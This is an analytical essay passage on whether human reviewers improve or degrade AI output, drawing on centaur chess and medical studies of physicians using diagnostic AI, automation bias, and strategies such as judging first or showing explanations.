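A human partner can add nothing without doing harm. A person who always plays the engine's first choice has a fix rate and a break rate of zero, so the formula from the previous section gives exactly the engine's score. A centaur does worse than the engine only if the human overrides it wrongly, enters a move incorrectly or wastes time that the engine could have used.

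Clerical errors are the best documented of these. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists 15 of the Freestyle Battle's 435 games in which a blunder, a technical fault or an odd resignation changed or may have changed the result. In one, a player's mouse slipped, putting his queen on the wrong square, and he lost a game he should have drawn. In another, a player short of time thought he had blundered and resigned a position that was only slightly worse. The list also includes at least two engine bugs, so not every case was a human error.

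Such errors matter more as play improves, because when nearly every properly played game is a draw, one mouse slip can decide a prize. Zipproth warned the 2017 players that slips and lost connections could dominate the results. In the thread on the 33rd correspondence final, Uri Blass predicted that the only win might come from a player miscopying the engine's move.

There is less evidence of bad overrides. Blass traced one lost correspondence game to Black's 23rd move, where Stockfish recommended a different move. But players rarely publish which moves they chose against an engine's advice, so nobody can calculate their break rate.

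In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern argues that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade before the human became a net liability, and that it would have been shorter if researchers had taken more interest in computer chess. Gwern estimates that it lasted a year at most in the board game Go. The tournament results roughly fit Gwern's timing for chess, since centaurs were ahead in 2005 and about level in 2017. But the results don't show that the human became a net liability, because they are consistent with the human doing slight harm, slight good or nothing.

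Jon Edwards, the American winner of the 32nd correspondence championship, insists that people still steer the analysis. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, he played a bishop move that engines had rejected, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a knight. When he advanced the position on the engine four moves, to a bishop sacrifice that follows from it, the evaluation changed to a win for White. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about that sacrifice.

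This is an excellent example of a correct override, and Edwards checked it with an engine before playing it. However, the winner chose the example, and it predates the newest engines. Edwards is less confident in another article from the same year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, where he writes that neural-network engines have changed everything and that the main remaining hope for humans may be slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns.

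Edwards illustrates this with a game from the world final. He planned to make Black push a pawn three squares down the board, after which White's attack should succeed. Getting the pawn to the first of those squares took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force it to the next one, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw. He won two of his 16 games in the final, one through a clerical error, and took the title on a tie-break over three players with the same score.

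### Whether a weaker partner can still help

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested for the human contribution experimentally, using a program in place of the person. They paired Maia, which learned to imitate human players and plays at the level of a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Both played without looking ahead. When the two proposed the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a third program, called the manager, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

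In the first team the partners were of similar strength, with Maia slightly the better:

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager (best result) | 0.501 |
| Team, with a manager trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Team, with an "oracle" as manager | 0.799 |

The strong engine could have scored 0.942 by picking its own moves, but it was a mediocre manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each proposed move as though an expert, rather than Maia or Leela, would play the rest of the game. The trained manager was given only the position, not the proposed moves, and had learned from earlier results which partner tended to do better in similar positions. This is close to what Kasparov meant by process, and it supports the idea that knowledge of one's partners can be more useful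 than skill at chess.

The three tests in which Leela was the stronger partner are more relevant to a reviewer weaker than the AI. When the gap in strength was smallest, teams with either of the two realistic managers beat Leela alone, so Maia's suggestions helped even though Maia was weaker. At the two wider gaps, neither manager could identify the moves Maia got right, and the teams no longer beat Leela.

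Only the oracle still gained from Maia at every gap. It tested each proposed move by simulating the rest of the game with the opponent's exact replies. It used Maia's suggestions sparingly, which implies that a few important moves accounted for most of the gain.

Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a sign of large untapped potential in human-machine teams. That may be too hopeful, because anyone who can foresee the result of each option will benefit from having two options, whoever proposes them. The study did not pair Leela with a second program that was as weak as Maia but not human-like, so it can't show how much of the oracle's gain came from Maia's human style. It also had no human participants.

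The extra options need not come from a human or a human-like program. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* had held up freestyle chess as a model for future work, quotes a report on a Google DeepMind program in his Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*. The program combines up to ten chess systems with different strategies and switches between them when one gets stuck. It played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone. The program also does the choosing among engines that had been a large part of the human's job in centaur chess.

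### How far chess generalises

A reader objected to Gwern's comment, arguing that we can learn little about other human work from a game with full information and limited options. Gwern answered that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while centaurs were winning. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't show that chess results generalise to other work, whether those results favour centaurs or engines alone.

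In chess, it is unusually hard for a person to add anything to an engine's work. Both partners have the whole board in view, so the human cannot have a decisive fact that the program lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A doctor who has examined the patient may well have one. The rules of chess also stay the same, so an engine's training does not go out of date. And because every game ends in a definite result, developers can have engines play each other as often as they like and keep whatever wins. Few professions can score their work so easily, so engines may have overtaken centaurs faster than AI will overtake reviewers elsewhere.

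In other ways, reviewing AI output is easier in chess than in most jobs. Edwards could test his bishop move by playing it out with an engine first, but a manager who prefers a different job applicant can't see how both would turn out before choosing. The centaurs were also volunteers who enjoyed the work, knew their engines' weaknesses and, in correspondence chess, had days to think about a move. Most people who review AI output at work have much less time for each decision and far less practice with the system.

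## Medicine: physicians who set aside correct AI advice

Unlike the chess evidence, several medical experiments include a clean score for the AI alone, and physicians using AI often scored below it. Some lost points because they asked the AI little or nothing, and others because they left its correct advice out of their answers. This under-reliance is the best-documented loss in the medical research.

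### Two errors in reading X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history. The history made them more accurate, but on average the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

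Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a reasoner who combines evidence correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own impression, and treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image.

To see the effect of this underweighting, suppose that half of a set of X-rays show a disease. For one X-ray, a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease and the AI estimates 90%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and 9 to 1. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight uses the square root of its odds, 3 to 1, and gets 3 to 4, or 43%. This radiologist reports no disease, although the correctly combined estimate favours disease.

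The other error is counting shared evidence twice, which makes people too sure of themselves. If the radiologist and the AI both estimate an 80% chance of disease from the same shadow on the lung, the chance is still about 80%. Someone who counts the shadow twice multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Discounting the AI's estimate offsets some of this double counting when the two agree, but it can leave the radiologist with a wrong answer when they disagree and the AI is right.

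The AI's estimate appeared on the screen automatically, so this experiment had no elicitation gap, and the radiologists' errors came from how they weighed what they saw.

Radiologists may still have more to add than most physicians. In an August 2026 article in JAMA, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone may soon outperform physicians who use it, but they make an exception for radiology because AI has not reliably beaten radiologists. Two of the article's four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians.

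### The trials with GPT-4

The best-known result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, or with the reference sources alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps.

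The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it.

Those 16 points probably reflect both under-reliance and an elicitation gap, since the researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

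The 92% is also imprecise, because it comes from six cases that the researchers ran three times each. After statistical adjustment, they estimated that the model scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. GPT-4 was probably better than these physicians on these cases, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

A second trial by much the same team found no such loss. In this trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, such as which treatment to choose, rather than diagnosing them. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and within a point of GPT-4 alone. BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025), a news release from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, reports that 3.7% of the assisted answers could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of the unassisted ones. The potential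 for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups.

GPT-4 scored only about six or seven points higher than unassisted physicians in this trial, so the physicians had less to lose by ignoring it. That may explain much of the difference between the two results, though the types of question also differed.

A third trial also found no clear deficit. Everett and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. The AI then wrote a synthesis showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, which made its advice hard to overlook. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Neither AI-assisted result differed significantly from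 the AI's own accuracy. With only 70 clinicians, the trial could have missed a moderate deficit, but it suggests that the large loss in the 2024 trial was partly due to giving physicians only a chat window and leaving them to work out how to use it.

### How NOHARM scores a plan

Wu and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments to use a recent model. Their benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), uses cases adapted from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice and the specialist answers based on the patient's record. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from 4,356 consultations and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists approved 100 of the candidates, ten in each of ten specialties.

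The 101 participating physicians were all generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. They wrote 606 plans, 202 in each of the three conditions (no AI, GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked). When the trial took place in April 2026, GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the benchmark under one of the study's standard prompts.

Wu and colleagues scored the plans with a severity-weighted F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. The harmonic mean is low if either one is low.

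The scoring gives an error a weight of 1 if it could cause mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three experts who rated the action agreed that it was severe. Partly right recommendations, such as the correct drug at a different dose, earn half credit.

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Leaving out one of them could cause severe harm, leaving out either of two others could cause moderate harm, and the remaining four are minor. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. Two physicians write plans, and each also recommends one mildly inappropriate test:

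| Appropriate actions in the plan | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The severe one and one moderate one (2 of 7) | 32/44 = 73% | 32/33 = 97% | 83% |
| Everything except the severe one (6 of 7) | 20/44 = 45% | 20/21 = 95% | 62% |

A short plan can therefore score higher than a long one if it contains what matters most. The exact weights are somewhat arbitrary, though. Wu and colleagues chose them because the models' ranking stayed stable when the weights changed slightly, and did not derive them from patient outcomes.

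On this score, physicians made statistically significant gains both with GPT-5.4 and with a free choice of resources, but they still scored below the leading models. LiSA, AMBOSS's own product, which searches medical references before it answers, had the highest score on the benchmark at 86.15%, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026).

LiSA's advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst system. Taking no action while the patient waited for a specialist would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so by this measure even the worst system's advice was safer.

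### What the physicians left out

Wu and colleagues kept the chat transcripts, so they could partly separate the two losses that were mixed together in the GPT-4 trial. All 101 physicians had GPT-5.4 available for some of their cases, but only 72 ever sent it a message. The other 29 never asked for its advice, so they could not have overruled it.

The physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 did so on 222 cases. They relied on it too little, leaving out many of its appropriate suggestions. They also thought of appropriate actions that it had not mentioned.

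The number of messages in a conversation had almost no correlation with the plan's score (−0.08). This suggests that asking more would not have helped much on its own, but the evidence isn't strong, because most conversations were very short and physicians may have asked more about the cases they found difficult.

There are also signs of an elicitation gap. General-purpose models scored higher when the researchers' prompt asked for a complete set of recommendations. Changing case details that should not have affected the advice lowered every model's score. Clinical AI products did worse when testers typed in a subset of the cases by hand than they did in automated testing, although the tests took place up to two months apart, so product updates may explain some of the difference. Still, a busy physician who types a summary into a chat window probably gets worse advice than the leaderboard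 suggests.

OpenEvidence (2026) announced that when physicians could choose their own tools, they consulted its medical search engine for 22.3% of their answers and outside chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for 19.8%. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with higher scores. They made that comparison after the fact, and physicians who favour a particular tool may differ in other ways.

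### Whether an omission is a mistake

A physician who leaves out an AI's suggestion loses points on NOHARM even if they had a sensible reason. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of AI systems' severe errors on the benchmark, so the score depends heavily on completeness. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues accept that generalists and models may not have treated these as part of the task, even though the instructions asked for them.

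They checked this by penalising long answers and, separately, by leaving out whole categories of action, such as counselling or referrals. The ranking of the models hardly changed in either case. However, these checks compare AI systems with one another, so they don't show whether the gap between physicians and models would shrink under a score that gave less weight to completeness.

Cost is another reason to hold back. The experts who rated the actions were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore expense. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. A physician who removes tests from an AI's list may therefore save the hospital a lot of money but lose points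 on the rubric.

This objection is only partly right. NOHARM also lowers a plan's precision for including doubtful actions, though at a reduced weight, so a model cannot score well just by recommending everything. The omissions that counted most were of actions that three physicians unanimously judged could cause severe harm if left out. Thrift is a poor reason to omit those, though it may well be a good reason to drop the many minor suggestions that physicians rejected.

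The result is also limited because the reviewers were generalists answering questions that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist. A nephrologist reviewing AI advice about kidney disease might correct more errors and would probably recognise good advice more readily. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the findings might not apply to hospital wards or simple visits.

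### AI systems as reviewers

Wu and colleagues also tested AI models as reviewers. In some tests a model revised its own plan, in others a second model revised the first one's, and in others one model merged several independent plans. The tests used three leading models. Each reviewing model received the whole case and everything the earlier models had written.

Review helped only when a strong model did it last. A team assembled without regard to its members' order or relative strength could perform worse. Review by a different model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes. But the choice of final model mattered more than whether the team was mixed.

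A weak reviewer can make a good answer worse without being tired, proud or suspicious of machines, though those traits may add to the losses when physicians review. A hospital therefore cannot fix the problem just by replacing its human reviewer with a second model. It would first have to know which of the two models is better at its cases.

### RareLens

The clearest recent case of under-reliance concerns rare diseases. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that puts each case to several language models and has learned to combine their differing answers. It first flags patients who may have a rare disease, then proposes a diagnosis, revises it when test results arrive, recommends treatment and predicts how the patient will fare.

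The researchers tested RareLens with 23 physicians from 10 hospitals on 1,287 past cases, of which 371 involved a rare disease. The physicians read each case and committed to an assessment before seeing RareLens's conclusion. Every assisted physician received the AI's advice without having to ask for it, so a poor prompt cannot explain the results.

On the rare cases, the three conditions compared as follows:

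| Share of rare cases | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as possibly rare | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Still right after the first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Right at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The last row corresponds to about 3, 37 and 79 of the 371 cases. It exaggerates the differences at each stage, because a case counts only if all five stages are right. If the stages are independent, lowering accuracy at each one from 90% to 80% cuts the share of fully correct cases from 59% to 33%. The first row better shows how the physicians responded to a single piece of advice. Seeing RareLens's output closed about half the gap between their own detection rate and the system's.

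Chen and colleagues also counted how often the physicians changed their answers. At the flagging stage, assistance turned 49.8% of their wrong answers into right ones and 7.3% of their right answers into wrong ones. For the first diagnosis, the figures were 47.4% and 4.8%. These rates start from the physician's answer, whereas the fix and break rates defined earlier start from the AI's. Physicians mostly changed their answers for the better, but about half of their wrong answers stayed wrong. RareLens must have been wrong in some of those cases too, but it did better overall than the assisted physicians, so they evidently kept many wrong answers after it had given them the right one.

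The study did not measure why physicians set aside correct advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians stuck to their first impressions, which the order of work would encourage, or distrusted an algorithm that contradicted them. The second explanation has some support elsewhere. According to epocrates, aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

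Another possible reason is that doubting an alert about a rare disease is usually sensible. Rare diseases made up 29% of the cases in this study but affect only an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. In earlier testing on a similar mix of cases, RareLens detected 77.8% of rare diseases and correctly cleared 93.5% of other patients, so 82% of its alerts were right. If a clinic saw 1,000 patients and 50 had a rare disease, the same system would raise about 39 correct alerts and 62 false ones. A physician who had learned in such a clinic to dismiss warnings about rare diseases would do badly in the experiment. This may explain part of the under-reliance at the flagging stage, but it less easily explains why many physicians also kept a wrong diagnosis.

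### Pooled results

Meta-analyses of physicians using language models mostly address the easier question of whether a model helps physicians. Bokov and colleagues describe two from 2026, one by Wang and colleagues and one by a team led by another Chen. On average, clinicians with a language model did better on several measures of diagnosis than those without one. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. There was also a substantial risk that the averages were biased by flawed studies or by disappointing results going unpublished. The averages suggest that language models help clinicians, but they do not show whether the same clinicians would have beaten the model alone.

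An older disagreement is about how well the models perform by themselves. One meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI over physicians. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues dismiss it because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable if the question is how AI performs now, but it applies equally to the 92% figure, which came from a model that is several generations old.

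### The level of AI alone in 2026

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, gives a better idea of what AI can do without a physician. In most of the trials above, the models received the whole case at the start, but MAI-DxO has to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. It was right on 83% of complex cases in results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, as reported in Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Generalist physicians who could use reference materials scored 36%, according to Microsoft AI's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

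An earlier version of the study drew fair criticism. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that its cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine, which selects cases for their extraordinary difficulty. The 21 physicians, who averaged 20%, were generalists and could not use search engines or ask colleagues. The newer version addresses part of this criticism by allowing reference materials and adding ordinary cases. Physicians did better under those conditions but remained far behind the AI. They still worked without colleagues or specialists, and Microsoft was still testing its own product.

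These scores compare the AI with physicians who did not have it, so they cannot show whether physician review would make MAI-DxO's answers better or worse. The formula for fixes and breaks gives a rough idea of how good a reviewer would need to be. Suppose a system is right 83% of the time and a physician corrects one in five of its errors. To avoid lowering its accuracy, the physician would have to leave about 96% of its right answers unchanged. A generalist who solves 36% of such cases alone would often disagree with the system, but would have to accept its answer nearly every time it was right.

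### From written cases to patients

Nearly all of these results come from written cases, which favour AI because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and put them into words. Even MAI-DxO, which asks questions, gets its answers from a simulated case rather than from a frightened person who may forget to mention a medicine. A physician in the room might notice a decisive fact that the AI lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and could then be right to set aside its advice.

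In a paper in Science in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared second opinions from a language model and from physicians on randomly selected patients in a hospital emergency room. The model did well, but an expert quoted in Medical Brief cautioned that the study does not show that AI is safe for routine clinical use. Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician", which helps care for patients under a doctor's supervision, still trailed experienced physicians in simulated care, according to The Decoder. Where physicians do better than the AI, overruling it may improve the patient's care.

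In real clinics, the benefit of AI advice may most often be lost because nobody consults the AI. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial in an emergency department where the AI was highly accurate, but tired doctors stopped clicking on it as their shifts went on. They did not reject its advice, because they never saw it, but the result for the patient is much the same. Experiments with written cases are likely to understate this problem, since their participants have volunteered and have only a few cases to get through.

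Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) covers a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. This result could mean that the doctors ignored good suggestions, that the software made few good suggestions, or that the doctors accepted both good and bad suggestions and the effects cancelled out.

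## Accepting wrong advice, and why that is a different failure

Reviewers can also make the mistake of accepting wrong advice from an AI because a machine gave it, which is called automation bias. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this tendency in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision software.

Automation bias (accepting wrong advice) and harmful overrides both leave wrong answers in the reviewed output, but only harmful overrides can lower the score below that of the AI alone. A reviewer who accepts every answer gets the same score as the AI, just as a centaur, a human playing chess with an engine's help, plays only as well as the engine by always choosing its first move. Automation bias therefore cannot explain why physicians using GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone.

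The harm from accepting wrong advice shows up when we compare the reviewer using AI with the same reviewer working alone. Suppose a nurse who judges 85% of cases correctly starts accepting every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time. The nurse's accuracy falls by 15 points. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same habit would raise the nurse's accuracy by 10 points. Accepting everything can therefore work well for years and then become dangerous if the system deteriorates and the reviewer does not notice.

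### Heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system malfunctioning. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

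Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block the participants did worse than the AI, so they must have changed roughly a tenth or more of its right answers to wrong ones. In the other three they beat the AI but did worse than people judging unaided. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the reviewed result either beats the AI alone or at least doesn't fall below the human alone. The participants failed to beat the AI when it was good, and fell below the unaided human standard once it was bad.

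The unaided score comes from half the participants, who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these initial answers did not change significantly across the four blocks, so the later recordings were probably not much harder, and most of the fall came from the AI's advice.

When the AI was wrong every time, participants scored 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

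The experiment is artificial, which could make the problem look larger or smaller than it is in practice. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a physician would normally have the patient's other symptoms to go on. But a real fault might be subtler, and the physician would be busier.

### Intensive care

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past intensive-care cases. Participants saw each patient's data either alone, with an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others.

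*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without AI, so a fall of 100% means that they no longer told them apart at all, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the wrong patients.

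The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so combining the two well might have produced better results than either alone. But participants misjudged those easy cases when they saw a misleading prediction.

The figures are for very accurate and very misleading predictions, so the overall effect depends on how often each occurs. If every prediction were one or the other, and each type had an effect in the middle of its range, participants would do better with AI on average unless more than about 36% of the predictions were misleading. This is a crude calculation, and Morey and colleagues warn against relying on such averages because in intensive care one missed emergency can outweigh many small improvements.

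### False patient labels

In both of these experiments, participants had to work out from the case itself that the AI was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also showed physicians the results of their decisions, but the feedback did not correct them either.

The 223 physicians, recruited online, imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

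| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug works (105 physicians; correct rating 50)** | | |
| Share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Drug does nothing (118 physicians; correct rating 0)** | | |
| Share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug worked, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. At those rates, withholding the drug prevented nearly seven recoveries among the average physician's 30 "low" patients and fewer than two among the 30 "high" ones.

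Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the experiment with the working drug, they left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without it. Limited evidence is a weaker excuse for their judgment in the other experiment, where the drug was useless. They treated about 11 "low" patients there and left 19 untreated, and the recovery rate was 70% either way, yet they still rated the drug at 47.

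Automation bias explains only part of this. People easily credit a treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and neither experiment included a group without labels. The AI's contribution is the difference of about 20 points between the ratings for the two labels. Trusting the labels at the start was also reasonable, since Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated them.

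In the experiment with the working drug, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others. Reviewers' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will use it.

### Distrust and discrimination

Making reviewers more suspicious of all AI advice leads them to override more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The fix rate and the break rate rise together, which usually does more harm than good when the AI is strong.

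In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often a reviewer follows the AI from how well the reviewer chooses when to follow it. They look only at cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree. Reliance loss is the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases.

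Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 scans, and one of them is right each time. On the 50 blurred scans the radiologist is right 40 times, and on the 50 sharp scans the AI is right 45 times. The result depends on which scans the radiologist overrides:

| The radiologist overrides the AI on | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No scans (AI alone) | 55 |
| 50 scans chosen at random | 50 on average |
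| 25 of the blurred scans | 70 |
| All 50 blurred scans | 85 |

Overriding the AI on half of the scans is exactly right here, but a radiologist who picks them at random still does worse than the AI alone. This radiologist falls 35 points short of the best result, and all of that is discrimination loss. The radiologist who overrides only 25 blurred scans follows the AI too often and so has a reliance loss of 15 points, but easily beats the AI.

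The distinction also explains a puzzle that Guo and colleagues point out. When people using AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that those people relied on it too little. Yet some of the same studies find that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting the AI's wrong answers. Both can be true if people reject the AI when it is right and accept its answers when it is wrong.

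An earlier experiment on mammograms shows how experience can improve discrimination. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. If the published averages hold for those 40, they give these fix and break rates:

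| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions fixed | Right suggestions broken | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 71% |
| Suggestions used unchanged | – | – | 70% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but rejected no more of the right ones. If they had simply been more distrustful, they would have rejected more of both. The inexperienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones, and scored eight points lower than the suggestions alone.

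Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, though some of those may have been hard to read anyway. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and 30% of them were wrong, so the overall scores do not predict how radiologists would do with a better system.

### Forming one's own view first

Many researchers have proposed that reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They hope reviewers will then think about the case properly and treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

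Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. It should have been most useful in the last block, when the AI was always wrong, but the participants who had judged first scored 52% in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This doesn't establish that judging first is harmful. There were only 24 people in each group, and a simple test on the last block alone suggests that chance would produce a gap this large slightly less than one time in ten. Over all four blocks, the groups scored about the same.

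Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. As the AI became less reliable, the participants who judged first grew less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have taken their growing disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite problem among veterinary radiologists. Nineteen of them checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The eight who judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's advice changed their minds on only about 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with it. They may have been harder to persuade than the participants in the heart-sound experiment because they were specialists doing familiar work, while nearly half of those participants had no professional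 experience.

Judging first made the veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts were expected to agree most, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, against 96% for the others. With so few participants, these differences are too small to be reliable, but they are consistent with a general distrust of the AI.

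Gaining four points on the AI's errors and losing two on its right answers raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the change would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. Both groups scored below the AI, with 91% for those who saw its answers immediately and 90% for those who judged first.

Fogliato and colleagues also cite experiments in which lay participants who judged before seeing the advice accepted less wrong advice or were slightly more accurate. Judging first may have other benefits, such as keeping reviewers in practice. But the evidence that it improves accuracy with a strong AI is weak.

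### Explanations

An explanation could in principle help reviewers tell right advice from wrong, because they might spot a flaw in the reasoning behind a wrong answer. In the intensive-care experiment, the notes highlighting relevant data made no significant difference when participants also saw the AI's prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

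The results for language models look better at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a list of five possibilities. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought smaller gains that could be due to chance.

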